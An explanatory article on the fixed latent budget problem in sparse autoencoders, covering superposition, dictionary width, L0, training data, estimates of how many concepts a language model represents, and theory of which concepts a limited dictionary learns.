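# The fixed latent budget problem in sparse autoencoders

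## What a sparse autoencoder is and what its latent budget means

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model to make that activity readable. It rewrites the activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Each direction is called a latent, and the whole list is called a dictionary. Researchers choose the number of latents, or the latent budget, before training. The fixed latent budget problem is the worry that this number is always far too small, because a language model represents many more concepts than any dictionary has latents. Most concepts therefore go without a latent, and rare, specialised concepts are more likely to lack one than common ones. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Why mechanistic interpretability needs a paradigm inversion*, call this problem the "Fixed Latent Budget Constraint".

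### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers called an activation vector, which has thousands of entries in large models. The vector contains whatever information the model has computed about the token by that layer, for instance that it belongs to a French sentence about tennis.

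Reading the list one number at a time reveals little, because a single number can reflect several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A more promising unit is a direction, which is a particular pattern across all the numbers. If tennis has one direction and French has another, the activation vector for a token in a French sentence about tennis is roughly the tennis direction times the strength of tennis, plus the French direction times the strength of French. Researchers call the idea that activations combine directions in this way the linear representation hypothesis.

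A network can represent more concepts than its space has dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Using these directions causes interference, meaning that when one concept is present, others look faintly present too. If each concept is absent most of the time, collisions are rare and the interference does little harm.

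Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks trained to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent four times in five), it stored four, as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is "very unclear" what carries over from toy networks to real ones. Still, superposition is the standard reason for expecting a large model to hold more concepts than its activation vector has dimensions, and it is why a dictionary needs more latents than the vector has dimensions.

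### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder passes its input through a middle layer and then tries to rebuild it. The middle layer is longer than the input, whereas an ordinary autoencoder's is shorter, and almost all of its values are zero for any one input. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) give the intuition in *Position*: all the text on the internet spans a huge number of concepts, but one sentence contains few.

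Write x for the activation vector and M for the number of latents. The encoder turns x into M activations, one per latent:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

W_enc is a table of learned weights with one row per latent, and each row measures how well x matches that latent's pattern. The learned offsets b_enc work as thresholds. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, so a latent whose pattern is absent stays silent. The decoder then builds a reconstruction, x̂:

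x̂ = W_dec · f(x) + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction. The reconstruction adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant vector. Training adjusts all these weights to make the following quantity small, on average over the training tokens:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_M(x))

The loss penalizes the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. Training averages this error over tokens, so a direction lowers the loss more if it reduces the error on many tokens, which is where the suspicion about rare concepts comes from. The loss also includes the sum of activations, known as the L1 penalty, which favors explaining each token with little total activity and, in practice, few latents. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Neither term measures meaning,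 so the loss does not require one latent per concept or latents that a person could name.

Sparse autoencoders differ in how they enforce sparsity. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its latent's direction, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening directions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations on each token, a design called TopK. A third design, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own learned threshold.

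When the method works, a latent can respond mostly to a single concept. In the study by Bricken and colleagues, Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens that activate one particular latent are in Arabic script. The share of tokens on which a concept is present is its concept frequency, p, so p for Arabic script is 0.0013.

### Two measures of quality

Variance explained is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces, or 1 − Var(x − x̂) / Var(x). The residual error, x − x̂, is the part that the reconstruction misses.

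Loss recovered measures how well a language model still predicts the next token when researchers replace the real activation with x̂. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) defines the scale in the usual way, where a reconstruction that is always zero scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. Setting the activations to zero makes a language model's predictions so bad that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues put their largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, into GPT-4 and got a score of 98.2%. By the measure they prefer, though, GPT-4 with this autoencoder inserted predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

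Both measures are averages over tokens, so they barely change if the dictionary is missing a concept that appears on one token in a million. A dictionary can therefore get a high score without covering rare concepts, and you can't tell from a low score which concepts are missing.

### Width, L0 and training text

The word "budget" can be confusing because a dictionary has three different limits: its width, which is the number of latents it contains; its L0, which is the average number of latents active on one token; and the amount of text it is trained on. Researchers can change any one of these without changing the others.

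*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) compares width to the number of words in a vocabulary and L0 to the number of words allowed in one description. Someone with a tiny vocabulary who sees a tree by a sidewalk every morning might coin the word "sidewalktree". The word saves a vocabulary entry and shortens the daily description, but it can't describe a tree without a sidewalk. Either limit can produce a merged word like this, so finding one in a dictionary does not show which limit was responsible.

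Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, had about 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 of them were active on an average token, and the dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance.

A sparse autoencoder may use fewer latents than it has, because some stop firing during training and never recover. Researchers call these latents dead and the rest alive. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire over a sample of 10 million tokens. They found roughly 2% dead in their dictionary of 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million, and 65% in the one with 34 million. Going from 4 million to 34 million latents therefore raised the number of alive latents only from about 2.6 million to about 12 million. The count depends on the sample, since a latent for a concept that appears once in 50 million tokens would probably look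 dead too. Gao and colleagues reduced the dead share to 7% at 16 million latents by changing the initialization and adding a loss term that revives dead latents, so most of the waste looks like a fixable training problem. Dead latents also complicate the idea that dictionaries are simply short of latents, since the 34-million-latent dictionary left about two thirds of its latents unused.

A poorly chosen L0 can damage latents even when there are enough of them. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained autoencoders with L0 set to 5, 11 and 18 on artificial data in which an average of 11 features were active at a time. With L0 at 11, the autoencoder learned the true features exactly. With L0 at 5, every latent mixed in pieces of features that tend to occur together, and the latents for frequent features were affected most, whereas people expect a shortage of latents to affect rare features most.

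In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of width and L0 separately in GPT-2. They trained TopK dictionaries at three widths (3,072, 6,144 and 12,288) and three values of k (32, 64 and 128), which sets L0, using the same amount of text each time. They then measured how often a latent that fires on a passage still fires on a paraphrase of it. For rare latents, defined as those that fire on 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors, this rate fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose, while reconstruction improved. Across widths, the rate changed by about two percentage points. The comparison excludes the very rarest latents. Researchers commonly raise width and L0 together, so they can easily attribute a drop in this rate to the wrong one.

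The training text limits which concepts a sparse autoencoder can learn, however many latents it has. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) note in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* that if examples were independent, a concept of frequency p would be absent from a sample of U tokens with probability (1 − p)^U. For a concept that appears on one token in a million, this probability is 37% for a sample of 1 million tokens and less than one in 20,000 for 10 million. Real samples are less varied than the formula assumes because neighbouring tokens tend to share a subject. Even when a concept does appear, one occurrence is rarely enough to learn its direction.

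Koriagin and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1 8B with L0 fixed at 32. In one set of runs, they trained every dictionary on 128 million examples, but some runs used only 1 million distinct activations, each repeated 128 times. In those runs, quadrupling the width from 16,000 to 64,000 latents raised variance explained only from 0.580 to 0.586. With 128 million distinct activations, the same widening raised it from 0.639 to 0.665, a gain about four times as large. In their longest runs, the number of distinct activations a dictionary needed before its score levelled off grew roughly in proportion to its width.

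Even that may understate how much text is needed, because reconstruction gets good before the latents match those learned from more text. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference. But in one set-up on the model Gemma-2-2B, with the width held constant, only 2% of the latents had a strict match in the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million. A full match isn't expected, since two runs on identical text with different random starting points also learn noticeably different latents.

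### The essay's claim and its three parts

O'Neill and colleagues write that language models have internalised "arguably trillions" of concepts and that a sparse autoencoder cannot learn them all. They argue that it inevitably prioritises frequent, generic patterns over domain-specific ones. They conclude that researchers should train sparse autoencoders on text from a single field, such as medicine, instead of on general web text.

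They say the piece "will not be an empirical or evidence-based paper", although it does summarise their own experiment with medical text. They don't explain how they arrived at trillions of concepts; one trillion would mean about 30,000 for every latent in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. All three work in industry and founded Parsed, a startup since acquired by Baseten, which runs AI models for business customers. The acquisition announcement quotes Jayasekara as saying that the world "doesn't need ever-bigger general-purpose models". A firm that sells specialised models has some interest in the conclusion that specialised tools work better, though this doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

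The claim runs together three statements that need separate evidence:

1. There are more concepts than latents.
2. Frequent concepts get the latents and rare ones do not.
3. The shortage of latents is the reason.

Nobody has a complete list of a model's concepts, so researchers can't directly check that the concepts outnumber the latents. They can measure coverage, which is the share of items on a stated list, such as chemical elements or cities, that have a dedicated latent in the dictionary. Even coverage depends on what counts as a concept. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and did not firmly commit to any of them.

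To show that frequent concepts get the latents, researchers need to know how frequent each concept is and whether the dictionary contains it. They also need to distinguish "frequent" from "generic", which the essay treats as a pair. Arabic script is a specialised subject in mostly English text, and rare at 0.13% of tokens. Bricken and colleagues nevertheless found several latents for it in a dictionary of only 4,096, trained on a one-layer model. O'Neill and colleagues go further in the abstract of *Resurrecting the Salmon*, claiming that a fixed budget captures "only" high-frequency, generic patterns. Taken literally, that is too strong. It is much more plausible that coverage tends to rise with frequency, which researchers can test.

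The causal statement is the hardest of the three to establish. A rare concept may lack a latent because the training text hardly contained it, because L0 was wrong, because training left usable latents dead, or because separating it from its neighbours did not reduce the loss. The clearest test is to add latents while holding the text and L0 fixed, and see whether the missing concepts appear. Switching from web text to medical text at the same width is a less clear test, because it both removes the concepts that were taking up latents and supplies many more examples of the medical ones. Adding latents is also not guaranteed to help. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly, by giving each region of the space its own latent, and still reveal nothing about the model's concepts.

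## Estimates of how many concepts a language model represents

Estimates of how many concepts a language model represents range from millions to no upper limit, largely because some are based on the number of things a model knows about, others on the number of directions that would fit in its activation space, and others on how much its weights could store. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, has 2.6 billion parameters and activation vectors of 2,304 entries. Storage limits rule out trillions of independent concepts in a model of that size but allow a few hundred million, far more than the number of latents in any dictionary discussed so far.

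### What the model knows about

Chris Olah, of Anthropic's interpretability team, estimated in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that Claude probably has at least a hundred times as many features as the 13 million the team had extracted. That would be 1.3 billion or more, most of them very rare in the training text. The extracted features included ones for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and which streets cross. Olah arrived at the factor of a hundred by assuming that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks.

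Olah gave two other hints that the model has many features the team hadn't found. Claude can say who Olah is, but the team was far from finding a "Chris Olah" feature, and the same must be true of a great many other people. The model may also have features that respond only inside one memorised passage, possibly a huge number of them.

Olah called these rare features the possible "dark matter" of interpretability, meaning that researchers can observe their influence but not the features themselves. He compared sparse autoencoders to telescopes that at first showed only the brightest stars and now show fainter ones, but may leave most of the sky dark unless they become far more efficient. O'Neill and colleagues instead use "dark matter" for the part of the residual error that a linear function can predict from the activation. Common concepts can also produce this kind of error, for instance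 if the autoencoder consistently underestimates their strength, so the size of the error doesn't show how many rare concepts are missing.

Anthropic asked readers to treat these notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The San Francisco argument is good evidence that the dictionary lacks latents for concepts the model represents, as is the finding that Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary covered only about 60% of London's boroughs. The argument is much weaker as an estimate of the total number of concepts. Its factor of one hundred comes from city geography, which has an unusually long tail of small local items that punctuation and grammar lack. If only a tenth of the 13 million features belonged to subjects with a tail like San Francisco's, the same reasoning would add about 130 million concepts instead of 1.3 billion.

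A model may also know about something without having a separate direction for it. For example, a city with 1,000 streets has 499,500 possible pairs of streets, and a model could represent any corner by activating the directions for its two streets together. It would still have to store which streets cross, but it could keep that in its weights and use it when a question comes up. Similarly, it might represent a coffee shop as a combination of a name, a neighbourhood and the general idea of a coffee shop. Claude's ability to answer questions about the shop therefore doesn't show whether the shop has its own direction.

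### How many directions fit

Another approach is to calculate how many nearly perpendicular directions a space can hold. Overlap between two directions is usually measured by their cosine similarity, which is 0 at a right angle and 1 when they are identical. Superposition relies on the number of nearly perpendicular directions growing exponentially with the dimension of the space. *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) credits Kainen and Kůrková with discovering this growth in 1993.

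Nobody has to arrange the directions carefully, because random ones will do. *Approximation with Random Bases* (2015) derives how many, and the argument goes roughly as follows. Choose a direction in d dimensions and a limit e on the cosine, ignoring its sign. The share of all other directions that break the limit is at most about exp(−d·e²/2). A set of N random directions has fewer than N² pairs, so the expected number of pairs that break the limit is below N²·exp(−d·e²/2). This stays below one as long as

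N < exp(d·e²/4)

For Gemma-2-2B, where d = 2,304, the formula gives about 4 × 10⁵ directions at e = 0.15 and about 10¹⁰ at e = 0.2. A trillion directions fit at e = 0.22, where the closest pairs are still about 77 degrees apart. Allowing slightly more overlap therefore makes room for trillions of concepts. The limit applies to the closest pair, and most directions overlap less. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) puts the average direction's closest neighbour at a cosine of about 0.15 for a billion features in about 2,000 dimensions.

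The formula gives a lower bound, which is sometimes much too low. At e = 0.1 it gives 317 directions, although 2,304 dimensions have room for 2,304 at exact right angles. Upper bounds are even less informative. In *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, Luisto (2025) calculated one for 768 dimensions from how many non-overlapping patches fit on the surface of a sphere, and got about 10¹³⁴ directions at e = 0.1. The same method allows about 10¹¹⁶ directions at *exact* right angles, where the true maximum is 768. Luisto estimates that people can actually construct between about 1,000 and 100,000 directions at e = 0.1.

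The bigger problem is that all these numbers measure capacity, and a model need not use all its capacity. An untrained network with random weights and 2,304-entry activation vectors has the same capacity as Gemma-2-2B but has learned no concepts. Trained models also don't spread their vectors evenly. Luisto measured the vectors that several models assign to tokens before any processing. In the smallest GPT-2, the average cosine between two such vectors is 0.27, compared with zero for random directions. A token's vector probably mixes many concepts, so this doesn't show the angles between individual concepts, but it is a reason not to assume that those angles are random.

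Directions are also useless to a model unless later layers can tell which concepts are present. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, studied how many dimensions this takes for m concepts of which at most k are present at once. If each concept must be readable with a single linear measurement, whichever k are present, the number of dimensions has to grow roughly as k²·log m. A more elaborate, non-linear readout needs only about k·log(m/k). Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, relaxed the requirement by asking the linear readout to work with high probability for a given set of concepts, instead of for every possible set at once. Without noise, random directions are then enough if

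d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2m/δ)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error, on a scale where a fully active concept has strength 1, and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With ε = 0.5, δ = 1% and d = 2,304, the formula allows 15 concepts to be active at once out of a million, or 8 out of a trillion. Because a millionfold increase in the total only about halves the number that can be active together, the size of the space limits how many concepts can be active on one token much more than how many the model can represent. The formula guarantees these numbers, but larger ones may be possible. Researchers routinely train dictionaries with 50 or 150 active latents per token, and real concepts do not occur in random combinations.

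### What the weights can store

The strongest argument against trillions of concepts is the size of the model. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a language model can hold. They randomly generated facts as triples of a name, an attribute and a value, such as (Anya Forger, birthday, 10/2/1996), wrote them out as English biographies and trained models on the text. Because the facts were random, the models could not infer them from a pattern, and Allen-Zhu and Li could calculate the smallest number of bits each model must have stored to reach its accuracy.

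After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models across a wide range of sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter. After 100 exposures, GPT-2-style models stored about 1 bit per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter and gives an overall range of 2 to 4.

At 2 bits per parameter, Gemma-2-2B could hold 5.2 billion bits, or about 0.005 bits for each of a trillion concepts. Recording the answer to one unpredictable yes-or-no question takes a whole bit. Even if the model stored each parameter in 16 bits and wasted none of them, it would have 42 billion bits, or 0.04 per concept.

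A birth date in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies has 67,200 possible values, which takes 16 bits to store. A person's whole entry, which also includes birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun, takes about 48 bits without the name. A model the size of Gemma-2-2B could therefore store roughly 110 million such entries if it stored nothing else.

O'Neill and colleagues don't say which model they mean by "arguably trillions", but the experiment they report used Gemma-2 models. A much larger model would come closer to that number, but a trillion independent facts of 16 bits each would need 8 trillion parameters at 2 bits per parameter. For comparison, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about 1 trillion parameters.

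Facts convert only roughly into concepts, because the two are different things. But a model has to store some information for each independent concept, at least which words evoke it or what follows from it. Concepts that the model can derive from others by a general rule are not independent, and the rule takes up storage only once, however many concepts it produces.

A model's size also limits how many concepts it can compute with. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) examines how large a network must be to turn one set of features into another when both sets are in superposition. In one task, each of m input features must switch on a different output feature, and the pairing is arbitrary. The network needs different weights for each of the m! possible pairings (m × (m−1) × … × 1), so its weights must contain at least log₂(m!) bits. For a trillion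 features, that is about 38 trillion bits, or 15,000 for every parameter in Gemma-2-2B. If the model has 2 usable bits per parameter, the same formula gives a limit of about 200 million features.

More generally, Adler and Shavit proved for a broad class of tasks that n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, even though the same neurons can represent exponentially many. Their construction comes close to this limit. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) constructed networks of width d that compute in superposition and can emulate sparse logical circuits of width about d^1.5. For d = 2,304, that is about 110,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

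The computation limits assume that the connections between features are arbitrary, but language is much more regular. A rule such as "a word ending in -ed is usually in the past tense" covers thousands of cases, so a real model can represent more with each parameter. The figure of 200 million is best read as a rough ceiling on the number of concepts with no pattern connecting them, such as people's birthdays, and it assumes that the model uses its entire capacity for them.

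A rare concept may have no latent in the dictionary because the language model, whose storage is also limited, hardly learned it. When Allen-Zhu and Li made seven eighths of the training tokens junk, the models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20, even though each of those facts appeared 100 times in training. Researchers can check for this by asking the model about the concept before attributing the missing latent to the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, could name the London boroughs that its dictionary lacked.

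### Atomic and combined concepts

A language model can understand trillions of different phrases even though storage limits rule out trillions of *atomic* concepts, meaning those that the model does not build out of others. This is possible because most phrases describe combinations of concepts. About 1.4 million simple concepts form a trillion pairs, and 100,000 form about 170 trillion groups of three. If combinations count as concepts, "trillions" is an underestimate for almost any language model. The latent budget, however, depends mainly on the number of atomic concepts, because a dictionary with one latent for French and one for tennis can describe a French sentence about tennis without a third latent for the combination.

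The distinction is only useful if there is a fact about which concepts are atomic. In principle, someone could treat "French tennis" as basic and describe French and tennis in terms of it. Peng and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, such alternatives are mostly ruled out. Suppose that every activation is an exact sum of at most K directions from a list of M, that different small combinations never produce the same vector, and that the inputs include every combination of K directions in sufficiently varied proportions. Then no other list of the same length can describe the activations with K directions at a time. A shorter list can do it only by using at least 2K directions on some inputs.

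The conditions are demanding. Ordinary text doesn't contain every combination of concepts, and no one knows whether real activations are exact sums of this kind. Peng and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't prove atomic concepts exist, and that its conclusion is so strong that a sceptic could use it to argue against the linear representation hypothesis. They don't know how many atoms a model would have, but say the number is "likely very large".

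Some concepts don't divide neatly into atoms. In the same set of notes as the San Francisco argument, Olah discusses features that occupy several dimensions. If a model represents the time of the week as a continuous loop, with midnight on Tuesday lying between Tuesday and Wednesday, every point on the loop has its own direction and meaning. Someone could count the loop as one concept, as seven, or as infinitely many. A sparse autoencoder could use any number of latents to represent finer and finer points on it.

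The definition of a feature can make the count even larger. Garg and colleagues define a feature as any function that assigns a number to a text, whether or not a language model uses it, so the number of possible features is unlimited. This definition is sensible for a theorem about what a model could store, but it can't support a claim about how many concepts a particular model has learned.

The storage figures also suggest that models build most of their concepts from shared parts. At 2 bits per parameter, Gemma-2-2B could store only about 5 bits for each of a billion concepts, far too few to specify a separate, freely chosen direction with 2,304 entries. If the model has a billion directions, it must generate nearly all of them from a much smaller set of shared parts. A dictionary that found those parts would need far fewer than a billion latents. However, a sparse autoencoder is not guaranteed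 to find them, and it may still need separate latents for combinations whose directions are not simple sums of their parts.

### The cost of a billion latents

Suppose researchers took Olah's estimate at face value and wanted a dictionary with a billion latents for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Each latent needs 2,304 weights in the encoder and another 2,304 in the decoder. The total is

2 · d · N = 2 × 2,304 × 10⁹ ≈ 4.6 trillion weights

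The sparse autoencoder would have about 1,800 times as many weights as the language model. At 16 bits each, its weights would fill about 9 terabytes. A standard encoder also compares every activation vector with every latent, which takes about 2.3 trillion multiplications per token, roughly 900 times as many as running the language model.

Published dictionaries are much smaller. The widest in Google's first Gemma Scope collection have 2²⁰ latents, or about 1 million, at three layers of the 2.6-billion-parameter model, according to AlphaNeural's *gemma scope*, a copy of the model card. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers five Gemma 3 models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters, and its widest dictionaries also have about 1 million latents. According to an automatic summary of Google DeepMind's 19 December 2025 announcement on the site Endigest, this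 whole second collection has over 1 trillion parameters. A single billion-latent dictionary could be more than four times as large. In October 2026, Peng and colleagues still used at most 131,072 latents.

The two largest dictionaries mentioned so far have 16 million latents for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, models whose weights are not public. A dictionary with a billion latents would be about 30 times as wide as the larger of these and about 950 times as wide as the widest Gemma dictionaries. The ceiling of 200 million latents from the storage calculation would be easier to reach. At 2,304 dimensions, a dictionary of that width would have about 0.9 trillion weights, close to the total Google has apparently already trained across all of Gemma Scope 2.

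The amount of training text would be a problem even if the number of weights were not. Google trained its widest first-generation Gemma Scope dictionaries on 16 billion tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would appear about 16 times in that much text. Getting 1,000 examples of it would take about a trillion tokens.

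## Theory of which concepts a limited dictionary learns

No dictionary small enough to train in practice has a latent for every concept, so training has to leave most concepts out. In the simplest mathematical model, the most frequent concepts get one latent each and the rest get none, much as O'Neill and colleagues claim. This allocation changes if concepts differ in strength, tend to occur together or take up several dimensions.

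### Dividing latents among concepts

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes training as dividing N latents among concepts. It adapts the method from Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), which covers neural networks in general. When a network has limited capacity and many tasks, some much more common than others, its error is smallest if each extra unit of capacity goes wherever it reduces the total error most. The most common task gets the first units, the next most common then starts to get some, and tasks beyond a certain rank get none.

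Michaud and colleagues replace tasks with concepts and capacity with latents. Concept i has frequency p_i and gets n_i latents. L_i(n_i) is the average loss it causes when it is present, including the sparsity penalty. The best dictionary minimises

p₁·L₁(n₁) + p₂·L₂(n₂) + p₃·L₃(n₃) + …

subject to n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + … = N. To give each concept its own term, they need three assumptions:

- Each latent is active only when one particular concept is present.
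- The latent's direction lies in that concept's subspace, meaning the set of directions along which the concept can vary.
- The subspaces of different concepts are at right angles to one another.

For a token in a French sentence about tennis, the reconstruction error is a French error plus a tennis error. These two errors are at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem the total squared error is the sum of their squared lengths. The sparsity penalty also splits by concept, because it is a sum over latents and each latent belongs to one concept. The token's loss is therefore the French loss plus the tennis loss, and averaging over tokens weights each concept's loss by how often the concept occurs.

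The right-angle assumption can hold exactly only if there are no more concepts than dimensions, and in that case a huge dictionary would be unnecessary. With more concepts, it is an approximation. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real concepts overlap and that real latents sometimes mix concepts, and say they accept the assumptions "for the sake of expedience". The model also describes the best possible dictionary, and training can fall well short of that, as the many dead latents in some large dictionaries show.

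### Concepts that are simply present or absent

Suppose every concept is either absent or present with strength 1. A concept without a latent adds 1 to the loss each time it appears, while one latent reconstructs it perfectly and leaves only the sparsity penalty λ. If concept i appears with probability p_i per token, its first latent therefore saves p_i·(1 − λ) per token on average, and a second saves nothing.

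If a dictionary had a latent for a concept that occurs on 1 in 10,000 tokens but none for a concept that occurs on 1 in 1,000, moving the latent to the more frequent concept would lower the loss. The best dictionary with N latents therefore gives one to each of the N most frequent concepts. Each added latent goes to the next most frequent concept.

Real concepts also differ in strength. A concept with strength h causes an error of h² if it has no latent and a penalty of about λh if it has one, so a latent saves roughly

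p·(h² − λh)

or frequency times squared strength, less the sparsity cost. (The L1 penalty also makes the best activation slightly smaller than h, which changes the saving to p·(h − λ/2)².) With λ = 0.1, a concept of strength 3 deserves a latent ahead of a concept of strength 1 even if it is nine times rarer. A concept weaker than λ/2 never gets a latent, however frequent it is. TopK dictionaries have no penalty, but each active latent takes one of the k places on the token, so the cost is whatever another latent could have reproduced instead.

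The benefit of a new latent also depends on how much its direction overlaps with those already in the dictionary. If the direction for asthma has a cosine of 0.9 with the direction of an existing latent for lung disease, that latent can already reproduce 81% of asthma's squared strength, so a separate latent for asthma could add at most the other 19%. A dictionary may therefore leave out a specialised concept but learn an equally frequent one that is less similar to its existing latents.

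### How much a limited dictionary misses

How much a limited dictionary leaves out depends on how quickly concept frequency falls with rank. Theorists usually assume a power law, in which the concept of rank i has frequency proportional to i^(−s). Michaud et al. and Brill write the exponent s as 1 + α, while Peng et al. write it as α.

Take s = 1.5, an unlimited number of concepts and a dictionary with 16,384 latents. An occurrence is one appearance of one concept on one token. The share of occurrences that belong to concepts without a latent is the sum of i^(−1.5) beyond rank 16,384, divided by the sum over all ranks:

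(2 / √16,384) / 2.612 ≈ 0.6%

The dictionary covers 99.4% of occurrences but would lack 99.98% of concepts even if there were only 100 million.

The result is very sensitive to s, which nobody has measured well:

| Exponent s | Occurrences missed with 16,384 latents | Occurrences missed with about 1 million latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 49% | 36% |
| 1.34 | 3% | 0.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.6% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 0.004% | 0.00006% |

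The two lowest values come from what Michaud and colleagues call a "highly speculative" estimate, based on how quickly the loss of language models falls as they get larger. The value of 2 comes from Brill's model, which uses the mathematics of random clusters to predict how common different tasks are. A shortage of latents would ruin the reconstruction at s = 1.07 but barely affect it at s = 2.

A pure power law can also give the most common concepts impossible frequencies. If a token contains 50 concepts on average and s = 1.5, the most frequent concept would have a frequency of 19, but a frequency cannot exceed 1. One fix is to assume that the 17 or so most frequent concepts appear on every token and to give each other concept, at rank i, a frequency of 68·i^(−1.5), which keeps the average at about 50. A dictionary with 16,384 latents then misses about 2% of occurrences, or roughly one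 concept per token.

The same curve shows what happens to a specialised concept. Suppose a medical term appears on 1 in 1,000 medical tokens and nowhere else, and medicine makes up 1% of the training text. Its frequency in the whole text is

p = 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵

which puts it at about rank 36,000. A dictionary with 16,384 latents has none for it, but one with 65,536 does. In medical text alone, its frequency is 10⁻³. If frequencies there follow the same curve, the term moves up to about rank 1,700 and easily gets a latent in the smaller dictionary.

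This is the best case for O'Neill and colleagues' advice to train on text from a single field. The term overtakes concepts from law or football, which disappear, and some concepts found in every subject, whose frequencies stay about the same. It does not overtake other medical concepts, because their frequencies also rise by a factor of 100. So if medical text contained 20,000 concepts more frequent than this term, the smaller dictionary would still have no room for it.

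The amount of training text can also limit which concepts a dictionary learns. Brill calculates the effect of limited data separately, assuming that a network cannot learn a task that never appears in its training sample. On the curve above, the concept at rank 1 million would appear only about 1,000 times in the 16 billion tokens that Google used for its widest first-generation Gemma Scope dictionaries. Because frequency falls as i^(−1.5), a dictionary four times as wide would need eight times as much text for its rarest concept to appear equally often.

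### Frequent concepts and generic concepts

Frequency and strength determine how much a latent saves. Generality, meaning how many subjects a concept applies to, does not appear in the formula. The wording of a cookie notice is very specific but frequent in web text because many pages carry it. Irony can occur in writing on any subject, but it may well appear on fewer tokens. If it does, and the two are equally strong, the best dictionary would give a latent to the cookie notice first.

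A generic concept cannot be rarer than a specific concept it includes. Every token about asthma is also about disease, so disease is at least as frequent. But when one concept always occurs with another, the assumption that each latent serves only one concept fails, and a shortage of latents can then remove the *generic* latent.

Peng and colleagues illustrate this with pets. Suppose every token about a pet contains the concept "pet" and either "dog" or "cat", equally often. For simplicity, let all three concepts have strength 1 and directions at right angles to each other.

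- With one latent, the best direction is mostly "pet" with a little "dog" and "cat" mixed in. The latent fires for every pet and reproduces 75% of the squared strength.
- With two latents, the best dictionary has one for "pet plus dog" and one for "pet plus cat". Together they reproduce every token exactly, but neither fires for pets in general.
- With three latents, the dictionary can have separate ones for "pet", "dog" and "cat".

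Going from one latent to two therefore removes the only latent that responds to all pets. Peng and colleagues call the mixed latents "molecules". They expect the generic latent to return in wider dictionaries if L0 is also high enough.

The third latent is useful only if the strengths of "pet" and "dog" vary separately. If both are always 1, the two mixed latents already reconstruct the input perfectly. They also have a lower L1 penalty, since a dog token needs a total activation of 1.41 with a mixed latent and 2 with separate ones. More width would not restore the generic latent in that case, because the mixture would still have a lower loss.

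### Tiling a multi-dimensional concept

A simple on-off concept needs only one latent, but a sparse autoencoder might use thousands for a concept with several dimensions, which researchers call a feature manifold. Suppose a model represents the time of the week as a circle in two dimensions. Four latents, one for each direction along the two axes, can reproduce every point on the circle. Most points activate two of the four, and the total activation averages 1.27 for a circle of radius 1. A latent that points directly at a point on the circle can reproduce it with an activation of only 1. Giving short stretches of the circle their own latents, which is called tiling, therefore lowers the sparsity penalty a little.

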